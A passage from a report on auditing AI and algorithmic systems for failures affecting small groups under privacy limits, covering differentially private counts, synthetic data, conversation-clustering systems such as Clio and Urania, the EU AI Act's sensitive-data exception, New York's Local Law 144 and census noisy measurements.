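These margins are cautious because they have to hold for all 100 scores at once. If a group has 20,000 qualified members, the auditor can still meet the published requirement by recruiting 9% of them, instead of the 2% needed without noise. A group of 200 could not supply even the 450 people needed without noise, so the auditor would have to use fewer score ranges or accept detecting only very large differences.

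### Artificial and randomized records

A company can also send the auditor a whole dataset that it has altered to protect people's privacy. The auditor can then calculate any number of fairness measures without asking again. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues designed P2NIA to work this way. The auditor names a protected attribute and a number of records. The company runs its model on internal test data, then either randomizes every column or trains a generator to produce artificial records, and sends the result.

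An auditor without records from the platform has to invent profiles to test a model. In one experiment, a model was trained on the incomes of Californians, for which the true gap between men and women was 1 point. Testing it on people from other US states gave estimates of the gap that were wrong by 13 points on average. Records based on the platform's own users avoid this error.

P2NIA's results depend on favorable conditions. The randomization formula applies the main tests' ε of 10 to each column separately, so the guarantee for a whole record with 14 columns would weaken to ε = 140. Sex was the only protected attribute, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues instructed the generators to preserve the relationships between sex, the correct answer and the model's decision, the same relationships the audit measured. An auditor who later wanted to study older women could not rely on the same records.

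Generators without such instructions can badly distort small groups. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) compared three differentially private generators. PrivBayes, which builds its records from noisy counts, made minorities larger because it turns negative counts into zeros. PATE-GAN made them smaller. It trains several neural networks on separate parts of the data and combines their noisy votes on whether an artificial record looks real. When women or men made up less than 10% of the Adult data, PATE-GAN produced hardly any records for them at most privacy settings. When the data contained only a tenth of the usual number of handwritten 8s, it produced no 8s at all, even without privacy noise. DP-WGAN often kept the proportions about right at ε above 0.1.

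A group's size can change without changing its error rate. The rate changes when the generator alters the relationship between group membership and outcome. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 30% of a group of 1,000 people and 10% of the other 9,000, or 12% overall. If the generator learns the group's size and the overall rate but not the link between group membership and wrongful rejection, both groups will show a rate of about 12% in the data, which hides the disparity.

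Noise can also create a disparity. If the system wrongly rejected nobody in a group of eight, the true counts are 0 wrongful rejections and 8 correct decisions. When noise is added to both counts at ε = 0.1 and negative results are replaced with zeros, the averages rise to 5 and about 10. In artificial records based on these averages, the system would appear to have wrongly rejected a third of the group.

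Ganev and colleagues observed both kinds of distortion. They prepared data in which sex was unrelated to income or length of hospital stay, and PATE-GAN introduced a relationship at ε = 0.1 and below. For combinations of age, sex and race that were related to the outcome, PrivBayes weakened the relationship as the noise increased.

### Poor data that look complete

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits that rely on such data. They trained one model to predict whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and another to predict who had public health insurance in New York. They then audited both for racial gaps, first with the full test data and then with worse versions of it. They also created cases with a very large gap by reassigning most people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

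In the PrivBayes data, the groups appeared equal in every case, with the same confidence intervals whether the true gap was small or very large. Data from three other generators showed gaps, but smaller than the true ones. This seems to contradict the P2NIA results, but Zaccour and colleagues ran the generators without specifying which relationships the audit would measure.

Noisy counts of correct and incorrect decisions worked much better. With 1,000 people and ε of at least 0.5, the auditor was very unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion, and with more than 5,000 people an ε of 0.05 could be enough. However, each comparison involved two large groups (in a sample of 1,000 parolees, more than 400 would be white), so these results don't extend to a group of 20.

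Real records can mislead an auditor too. If the company removes some of the columns its model uses and the auditor runs the model on the rest, large gaps look smaller than they are. In the insurance data, removing only the two or three least important of the 19 columns made estimates unreliable. The auditor can count records and blank entries, but can't tell that a column is missing without knowing which columns the model normally uses.

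Noise also makes an altered figure hard to detect. If a system made nine errors in a small group, properly added noise at ε = 0.1 would reduce the count to zero or below about one time in five. A company could therefore falsely report zero, and the auditor would have no grounds to accuse it. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their design relies on the platform to run its real algorithm and report the scores truthfully. They expect legal penalties and the fear of bad publicity to keep platforms honest. Even a cooperative company can make mistakes. Facebook gave academics faulty data through a program called Social Science One, and the errors undermined research based on that data.

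### Privacy as a reason to refuse

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors receive. The example of Dana shows that even a fairness score can expose someone, and relevance scores can reveal health or other private information. Facebook has argued that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits what it can give researchers. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and some fear that people would learn to game their systems. An auditor could misuse the access to harm the business or fail to keep volunteers' data safe.

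A company that wants to avoid scrutiny can give the same reasons. Imana and colleagues report that Facebook provided advertising data without enough detail or accuracy for meaningful audits, and shut down accounts that New York University researchers used to study its ads. By 2022 Facebook and YouTube had announced programs for researchers, but these provided data only on public material such as posts and videos. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organization can release poor data and claim to be transparent while still hiding the disparities its system causes.

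An auditor can test a company's privacy argument by asking for less detailed data, such as counts for large groups with noise added. The company may fairly withhold exact figures on a group of ten, but if it refuses even the noisy counts, it needs a better reason than privacy. Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold counts, since a table of errors by group doesn't disclose how the software works.

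Government agencies have refused access too. The Dutch government would not allow a technical audit of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud using only counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each group. It could not see the underlying records or test the model, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

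## Finding rare failures in private chatbot conversations

Chatbot developers hold records of millions of conversations, in which people ask about illnesses, family disputes and business plans, so developers limit who may read them, even among their own staff. These records are also harder to audit than a lender's. A lender knows who applied and whether its software approved them, but a chat log is free text, usually with no record of which group the user belongs to or whether the answer was good. Several developers now have an AI model read the conversations and give human analysts only summaries of large groups of conversations.

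### How Clio summarizes conversations

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio for this purpose and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. It writes its summaries in English, with instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
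2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without personal details.
5. A model scores each description for privacy, from 1 (could identify one person or a few) to 5 (no identifying details). Clio removes descriptions that score below 3. A 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

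The paper gives no figures for the two minimums in step 3. On its help page, Anthropic says only that each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". Tamkin and colleagues also keep the number of clusters secret, because people coordinating misuse of Claude could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice.

In a test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information. The share fell to 1.5% in the first summaries, and none of the final descriptions scored below 4 for privacy. Clio also sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into the right one of 20 topics 94% of the time, and did nearly as well in each of 15 languages. But each language had about 1,300 conversations, so the test is weak evidence of how Clio handles a language with only 20 conversations. Claude wrote the artificial conversations, so they can't show how Clio handles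 a language that Claude writes badly.

Clio can find failures that many users share. Anthropic used it to check the filters that flag harmful conversations, and found that the filters often wrongly flagged requests for résumé help and chats about Dungeons & Dragons characters. The filters also often missed sexually explicit translations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviors, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

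### Twenty conversations in a million

Suppose 1 in 50,000 of a chatbot's conversations comes from one language community, and the chatbot misunderstands the user in a quarter of those conversations, compared with 2% of all others. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 20 from this community, including about five with the failure. Suppose also that each conversation comes from a different account and that a cluster needs at least 50 accounts, the minimum that Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) assumed in *CLIOPATRA*, a privacy test of a copy of Clio.

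Five conversations are too few for a cluster, and so are all 20. They probably wouldn't be grouped together anyway, because Clio groups English summaries by topic. A recipe question would join other recipe questions, whatever language the user wrote in. The analyst could ask for a count by language instead, but a count of 20 would also fall below the minimum. Speakers of a dialect would be even harder to find, because Clio's language question calls for an answer like "Arabic" rather than "Tripolitanian Arabic".

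Yet the sample contains strong evidence of the failure. If the true rate were 2%, five or more failures in 20 conversations would occur about once in 26,000 samples. An analyst who could see the two numbers would have good reason to investigate, even after checking several hundred languages. A larger sample would eventually get them past the minimum:

| Conversations sampled | From the community | With the failure | What the analyst sees |
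|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 5 | Nothing about the community |
| 5 million | 100 | 25 | The language, but no count of failures |
| 12.4 million | 250 | 62 | The language and, 95% of the time, the failures |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 250 | The language and the failures |

In the second row, the analyst may be able to recover the missing count by subtracting the 75 conversations without the failure from the 100 in the language, which leaves 25. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives a similar example and treats such a recovered count as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

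Cost is a minor obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49 at 2024 prices, so 12.4 million would have cost about $6,000. The minimum number of accounts is harder to overcome, because if the community has only 40 users, even a larger sample can't reach a minimum of 50.

The analyst can also target the sample. Clio has a screener, a model that answers one yes-or-no question about each conversation, and Anthropic used it before the 2024 US elections to select conversations about politics. Screening 50 million conversations for the language would find the community's 1,000, and the analyst could run the full analysis on those alone. But when the group is this rare, even a very accurate screener can select more wrong conversations than right ones. If it wrongly selected 1 in 10,000 of the other conversations, it would add 5,000, and the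 failure rate among the 6,000 selected would be 5.8% instead of 25%. Rechecking those 6,000 with a more careful model would take little compute.

Whatever the sample size, the analyst would need someone who speaks the users' language to read some of the conversations, because a model that misinterprets the language may also fail to detect those errors when it judges the answers.

### Why developers withhold small clusters

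The minimum protects people in this kind of community. A description of five conversations nearly describes what five individual people said. If a language has 300 speakers, most of them in one town, and a cluster shows that some asked about treatment for alcohol addiction, their neighbors might guess who they were. Anthropic calls this danger "small-group disclosure" and gives the example of learning something sensitive about the members of one recognizable local congregation. The number of people needed to hide someone depends on the subject. Anthropic considers narrowing a cluster to twenty real people much less serious when the subject is swimming than when it is ending a relationship.

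A fixed minimum also doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment of what is private, but it doesn't protect privacy completely. In tests with artificial medical conversations, Annamalai and colleagues found that neither minimum cluster sizes nor AI checks reliably prevented leaks, and that differential privacy did better. Anthropic considers the kind of attack they studied possible but too difficult to be worthwhile.

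Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from results it was about to publish. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. The two tests assumed different attackers, so their results can both be right.

In response to the second test, Anthropic planned to raise its minimums "substantially". If the minimum in the example rose from 50 to 500, an analyst would need a random sample of about 107 million conversations to have the same 95% chance of seeing the failures.

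A developer can avoid part of this conflict by letting a few authorized people see more. Anthropic already does this when it uses Clio to look for misuse. In those runs, Clio skips the minimums and the final check, and staff can trace results to individual accounts. If fairness audits worked similarly, a reviewer could read the five failed conversations and report only that the chatbot often misunderstands the language, which reveals nothing about any speaker.

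But users in a safety run come under scrutiny because they may have broken the rules, whereas here staff would read people's conversations because of the language they speak. Many speakers might object to that even if it was meant to help them, so the developer should ask for their consent first.

### What a formal guarantee costs

Google researchers built *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a differentially private system for the same task. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centers and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to each cluster's keyword totals. A model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation or summary. The privacy guarantee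 therefore holds even if the model ignores its instructions about personal details.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on public chat data. Without noise, Urania captured 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the weakest privacy setting they tested, where the parts of the privacy budget add up to a total ε of about 17, it captured 72%. This fell to 46% at ε = 14, 27% at ε = 8 and 8% at ε = 5. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest.

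Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage between the two weakest settings. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but their tests could not show which types. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a missing topic was absent from the data or lost to the noise.

The keyword list also removes detail. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language used in 1 in 50,000 conversations would be unlikely to appear among 200 keywords. The test could not have found a community using such a language anyway, because the model was instructed in the first step to ignore conversations that weren't in English.

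AI graders preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This preference is weak evidence of quality, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues think human graders might be more sensitive to the lost detail.

Much of Urania's loss comes from searching for unknown topics under privacy noise, so an auditor with a fixed question can do better. Suppose the developer decides in advance to count failed and successful conversations in each language and adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to every count. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the five failures would probably still be visible. A language with 20 conversations and a true failure rate of 2% would have five or more failures less than 1% of the time. A noisy count would therefore preserve most of the evidence that a minimum of 50 hides.

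However, the count has to combine language and failure, because separate totals would not show which language had the failures. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer private method, notes that existing work mostly counts one attribute at a time. The guarantee in this example would also cover only a single conversation, as Urania's does, so someone with ten conversations would have weaker protection.

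### Minimum sizes in recent studies

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and ranked countries by how often users made a kind of request only if more than 100 conversations contained that request. They also removed conversations that didn't fit their categories. The community in the example would have supplied about 42 conversations, ten of them with the failure, so this analysis would have missed it too.

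The study had a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, far stricter than any setting in Urania's original tests. Random sampling can produce such a low figure because an outsider doesn't know whose conversations are in the sample. For example, if each conversation has a 1 in 3,600 chance of selection, an analysis with ε = 5 for the selected ones guarantees everyone an ε of about 0.04. Even so, Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

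A result can meet the minimum and still be unreliable. Somalia ranked first for requests to change the lighting in an image, at 28.4%, just ahead of Malaysia at 28.3%. For a country that barely met the minimum, a rate of 28% would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points from sampling alone.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT included only results that combined data from at least 100 users. Anthropic has not published its minimums. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams design studies of about 250,000 conversations each, but the teams could not see the conversations. One team, from Stanford University, examined where people's work with Claude breaks down and found that friction was common but often productive. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about five from the community in the example, and one failure.

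The outside teams also found it hard to check their results because nobody could read the underlying Claude conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

Anthropic warns against asking the model to name a problem in every conversation, because it will always find one. An auditor who did this would report failures in every language, so the question needs an option such as "nothing notable".

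### Changing the user's name

A developer can also test for bias without sampling conversations from members of a small group. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used first names as a signal of group membership, since some chatbots store the user's name. A tester can give the chatbot the same request under two names and compare the responses. The request can come from any user, so the number of real users in the group doesn't limit the test.

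This method covers only the start of a conversation. If the first response changes, the user might have written something different next, so the tester can't replay the rest under another name. Tamkin and colleagues report that the study also covered only 66 common uses, which OpenAI identified from 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. A sample of that size would probably contain nothing from the community in the example.

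*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* acknowledges that a first name doesn't reliably indicate a person's group. The test is least informative about groups whose members have few distinctive first names. It also finds only failures that the name itself causes. If a chatbot misunderstands a language, it will do so whatever the user's name is, so the comparison will show no difference.

### Conversations that nobody keeps

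Some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their conversations. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this because it prevents anyone from stealing or misusing the logs, but it also prevents auditors from studying them.

Anthropic excludes some organizations with "Zero Retention" agreements even from its safety runs. The results in the Clio paper and the three outside studies of 2026 also leave out conversations from Team and Enterprise plans and from services that customers build on Claude. If most members of a small community use the model through a clinic's or school's service, they may be almost absent from these studies, even if the sample is large.

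Deletion also prevents an auditor from accumulating evidence. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a month, of which 20 come from the community and five of those 20 show the failure. A year of logs would contain 240 conversations from the community and 60 failures, enough to pass a minimum of 50. If the service deletes everything after 30 days, an auditor will never have more than about 20 of these conversations at once. If a user reports the failure in December, nobody can establish whether it began in March or how many people it affected.

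The developer could count failures by language before deleting the text and keep only the noisy totals, if the contract allows it. This would work for failures that someone thought of in advance. An auditor who later suspected a different problem, such as wrong medicine doses in one language, could not go back and count it.

Customers may keep their own logs, but each sees only a small part of the group. If 30 clinics each have eight conversations from the community, each would see two failures on average, and none could tell whether the others had the same problem. The clinics would have to pool their counts or rely on tests built without users' data.

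## EU and New York rules on data for bias audits

Auditors often lack data on small groups because the law stopped anyone from collecting it. The EU restricts who may record a person's ethnicity or religion, but makes an exception for finding bias in AI systems. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring software by race and sex, but lets the auditor leave the smallest groups out of the main comparison.

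### The GDPR's restriction on sensitive data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organizations from collecting or using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) compares these categories with the six characteristics that EU discrimination law protects. Disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation are on both lists. The other two protected characteristics, age and sex, are not special categories, so an auditor can compare men with women far more easily than one ethnic group with another.

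People can explicitly consent to the use of their sensitive data, but the consent is often invalid because they cannot freely refuse, as when an employer asks a job applicant. Most other exceptions depend on a separate EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed organizations to use sensitive data to correct bias in AI.

van Bekkum gives the example of an agency that uses students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home to look for grant fraud. Any of these could act as a stand-in for ethnicity, but the agency can't tell without knowing the students' ethnicity. Public statistics by postal code would not help much, because they describe all residents and not just students with grants. The example is based on a real Dutch audit, in which the auditors lacked data on ethnicity and had to test for bias against groups that the law doesn't specifically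 protect.

### The AI Act's exception and its six conditions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for deciding on public benefits, to check their training and test data for bias and correct any they find. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 10(5) of the original act let these providers use special categories of data when "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Under EU case law, this means that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.

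Suppose a provider of hiring software wants to know whether it wrongly rejects Roma applicants, who make up 50 of the 10,000 people in its test data. It would have to meet six conditions:

- (a) No other data would do the job, including synthetic or anonymized data. This is easier to show for a small group, because synthetic data can distort such groups or leave them out.
- (b) The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. These include pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes but leaves each person's recorded ethnicity unchanged, so the audit can still be exact.
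- (c) Only authorized people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
- (d) The provider does not send the data to other parties or let them see it.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

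Condition (d) causes the most trouble for audits of small groups. If 20 providers each have ten Roma applicants in their test data, together they have enough for a useful audit, but they can't use this exception to pool the records. Van Bekkum reads the condition as ruling out whole data-sharing platforms, although a provider may still receive anonymized data from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office. The condition also makes it hard for an independent auditor to examine individual records. The text does not specify whether a contractor working under the provider's instructions counts as another party.

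Condition (e), like the deletion of chat logs, can keep a provider from building up evidence on a small group. A provider with 20 new Roma test applicants a year would take more than three years to reach the 67 people needed to distinguish a 15% error rate from a 5% one.

The GDPR's data minimization principle also applies, so a provider may use no more personal data than it needs. Van Bekkum suggests that a provider could often test a sample instead of the full dataset. A random 10% sample would include only about five of the 50 Roma applicants, so the provider should keep all 50 and sample only from everyone else. But it may first have to ask all 10,000 applicants about their ethnicity to find those 50.

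### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act on July 27, 2026. It replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a six days before Article 10 was originally due to apply.

Article 4a(1) keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems, with the same six conditions and almost the same wording. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organizations that use them, and to both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They too must show that using the data is strictly necessary and meet all six conditions. The bias they look for must be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

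This helps in cases that the original exception did not cover. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the developer of a Dutch dating app that it had to correct its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum noted that the developer could not have used Article 10(5), because dating apps are not high-risk systems under the AI Act. The developer can now use Article 4a(2) if it meets the conditions.

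Deployers matter even more for small groups, because a fault may appear only when people use a system in a particular place. An employer can now check whether hiring software fails Roma applicants at its own company. Van Bekkum read the original exception as limited to bias in the data used to develop a system, which excluded monitoring the finished product. Article 4a(1) keeps that limit for providers of high-risk systems, but Article 4a(2) does not mention development data. Condition (d) still prevents an employer from sending the records to the provider, even if only the provider can fix the software.

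The amendment permits these extra audits, but Article 4a(2) states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text of the amended law, shows that providers of high-risk systems must still look for bias, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed their main duties. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for many systems in areas such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until those dates, a provider may use the exception to prepare, but the AI Act does not require it to test for bias.

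Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, even when an exception to Article 9 applies. Van Bekkum considered the provider's legal duty to look for bias the most plausible basis. Organizations that rely on Article 4a(2) have no such duty, so they need another basis, such as a legitimate interest. People can object to data use based on a legitimate interest, and a few objections could make the data on a small group unrepresentative.

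### How wide the exception should be

The European Commission proposed an even looser version in November 2025, with the stated aim of making it easier to comply with data protection law. The proposal would have opened the exception to all providers and deployers without requiring strict necessity. The recitals of the final law, which explain its reasoning, say that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk list can do serious harm, such as when a biased tool for assessing permit applications keeps certain groups from using public services.

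The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, two EU privacy bodies, supported the extension in principle. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the data collection does. But they wanted lawmakers to restore the strict necessity test, allow the new uses only where the possible harm was serious enough, and give examples of systems that would qualify.

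Lawmakers restored the test for everyone and added the permit example. They limited the types of bias that count but did not add a separate threshold for serious harm. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still says the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

The wider exception seems justified for small groups, because the deployer may be the only organization that knows who was affected. But it also lets many more companies hold a list of their Roma or gay applicants, and a leak could do lasting harm to the people on it. The six conditions reduce this risk only if regulators check that companies follow them.

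The Commission has also proposed a new exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for developing and operating AI systems, which would go beyond bias testing (Agence Europe, *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*). EU governments agreed on their position in October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, listed under *Digitaler Omnibus* on netzpolitik.org).

### New York's impact ratio and the 2% rule

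New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarizes its main duties: an employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. The law sets no minimum score for the software.

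The main measure is the impact ratio. For software that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For software that only scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The city's 2023 rules require these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. Its guidance doesn't let auditors fill in missing data by estimating a candidate's race.

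The rules also let the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 5,000 applicants, the cut-off is 100 people. Suppose 40 applicants are Native American:

| Group | Applicants | Share of data | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,000 | 60% | 600 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 1,000 | 20% | 180 | 18% | 0.90 |
| Black | 600 | 12% | 96 | 16% | 0.80 |
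| Asian | 360 | 7.2% | 63 | 17.5% | 0.88 |
| Native American | 40 | 0.8% | 4 | 10% | May be left out (0.50) |

The software selected Native American applicants at half the rate of white applicants, but the auditor doesn't have to report this ratio of 0.5. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

The rule is meant to deal with small samples, not privacy, but like suppression, it removes the group from the list of ratios. The concern about small samples is reasonable. If the software's true selection rate for Native American applicants were 20%, chance alone would push the ratio for a group of 40 below 0.8 about 29% of the time. If the true rate were only 10%, a standard test against the white rate would detect the difference only 22% of the time. With 100 applicants, the test would detect it about 70% of the time.

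The rule does not protect privacy, because the published summary must include the excluded group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for leaving it out. A reader can recover the missing ratio by dividing 10% by 20%. If the software had selected none of the 40, readers would learn from the summary that it had rejected all of them.

A percentage is also a poor way to judge whether a sample is too small. If 50 employers with the same mix of applicants pooled their data, as the rules allow, the audit might include 2,000 Native Americans. That is enough to measure their selection rate to within about two percentage points, but the auditor could leave them out because they are only 0.8% of the data. At an employer with 100 applicants, three Native Americans would be 3% of the data, and the auditor would have to include them. Even if the software selected 20% of every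 group on average, it would reject all three about half the time, making their impact ratio zero. A minimum number of people, with a margin of error beside each ratio, would work better.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Most employers have not published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer can decide that its software falls outside the law's definition and does not have to explain that decision, so the public cannot tell such an employer from one that ignored the law.

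For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. They found that many companies considered their software exempt, and that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. An auditor who can't get the data can't study a small group, even if the rules require a ratio for that group.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's complaint handling and inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed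 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

The comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants in these cases often don't know that software has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. The 2% rule affects only the audits employers carry out, so missing audits probably hide more failures than the rule does.

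### Data minimization and US agencies' racial disparity assessments

Privacy rules can hinder an audit even when the government has ordered it. In January 2021 President Biden told US agencies to assess whether their programs served racial and other groups equally. King, Ho and colleagues studied how agencies tried to do this in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (2023), and concluded that nearly 50 years of data minimization in the federal government had protected privacy but also created legal, technical and bureaucratic barriers to measuring racial disparities.

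Two laws account for much of the difficulty. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share personal records, so an agency that lacks data on race cannot simply get it from another. The Paperwork Reduction Act slows the collection of new data. Before asking ten or more people the same questions, an agency normally has to invite public comments for 60 days and then for another 30, and get approval from the White House budget office.

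The Internal Revenue Service, for example, does not ask taxpayers their race, so when Elzayn and colleagues studied its tax audits in 2023, they had to estimate race from names and addresses. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Such estimates would be much less reliable for Native Americans.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and in a second order that day told agencies to end their "equity action plans" for finding and reducing such disparities. Agencies are therefore no longer under a general presidential order to make these assessments. In March 2025 Trump ordered them to remove unnecessary barriers to sharing records with one another, to find waste and fraud. This could make it easier to link one agency's decisions to another's data on race. But the Privacy Act still applies, and the order does not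 direct anyone to use the shared records to compare how programs treat different groups.

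## Ways to audit small groups while keeping data protected

Suppose a system makes errors for 5% of its users, but made errors for 12 of the 40 members of one group. If the group's true error rate were also 5%, a result this bad would occur in about one in 2.7 million such groups. This is very strong evidence of a failure, but only someone who knows both the group's error count and its size can see it. An auditor can get closer to those numbers through better statistics, invented test cases, or rules that let a few people see the real data.

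### Noisy counts that users can correct

To correct for noise, an auditor needs the counts from before post-processing. The Census Bureau's Noisy Measurement File contains these counts for the 2020 census, along with the size of the noise. The Bureau published the redistricting tables in 2021 but did not release the first part of the file until June 2023, after an open letter from 62 researchers, a Freedom of Information Act request and a lawsuit.

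McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023), in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, explain how to turn the file into estimates. The file contains several measurements of the same population. For example, it gives an area's total Hispanic population, which users can also calculate by adding the separate counts of Hispanic children and adults. Users then average the results, weighting each by one over its variance. If one measurement puts a group at 52 people with a standard deviation of 6, and another at 44 with a standard deviation of 12, the first gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 50.4, with a standard deviation of 5.4 and no systematic bias.

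To rely on this estimate, an auditor has to trust only that the Bureau added the noise it described. But the file is hard to use. McCartan and colleagues found that its documentation was about eight pages long, that the key to the variables was in undocumented program files, and that most of its areas did not match ordinary census areas. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) warns that most analysts lack the background or computing ability to make the corrections. Newer methods, such as the one in *Best Linear Unbiased Estimate from Privatized Contingency Tables* (2024), combine the measurements across areas and tables and calculate confidence intervals.

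Even an expert gains little from the file of noisy measurements when studying one small place. Kenny and colleagues found that the average error in a block's total population was 39.1 people in the noisy measurements and 4.9 after post-processing. The median inhabited block has 23 people. Post-processing makes a single block's count more accurate by drawing on data for larger areas, but it overcounts small blocks by two or three people on average. This bias accumulates when an auditor adds up blocks, while independent noise partly cancels. By these figures, the noisy file gives a better total only when the auditor combines several hundred small, scattered blocks.

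An auditor studying a single place needs a margin of error for its published count. *An Approximate Monte Carlo Simulation Method for Estimating Uncertainty* (Ashmead, Hawes and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate one without weakening anyone's privacy. The method reruns the census algorithm on its published output instead of the confidential records, then measures how far the new results differ from that output. In tests on 2010 data, the resulting intervals were generally valid. One run costs about $1,500 for the redistricting data and $10,000 for the more detailed tables, so the 100 runs used in the test would cost about $150,000 or $1 million. In October 2024 the Bureau released resources that let experienced users apply the method.

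Publishers can avoid much of this work by planning the tables differently. Abowd (2023), in *Noisy Measurements Are Important*, argues that a better choice of published tables would have required fewer noisy measurements and no biased post-processing, and would have let the Bureau publish each figure's uncertainty directly. Such tables would help auditors of small groups more than the noisy file does, because auditors could use them without special training. The 2026 ban rules out both approaches for 2030.

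### Giving small groups more of the budget

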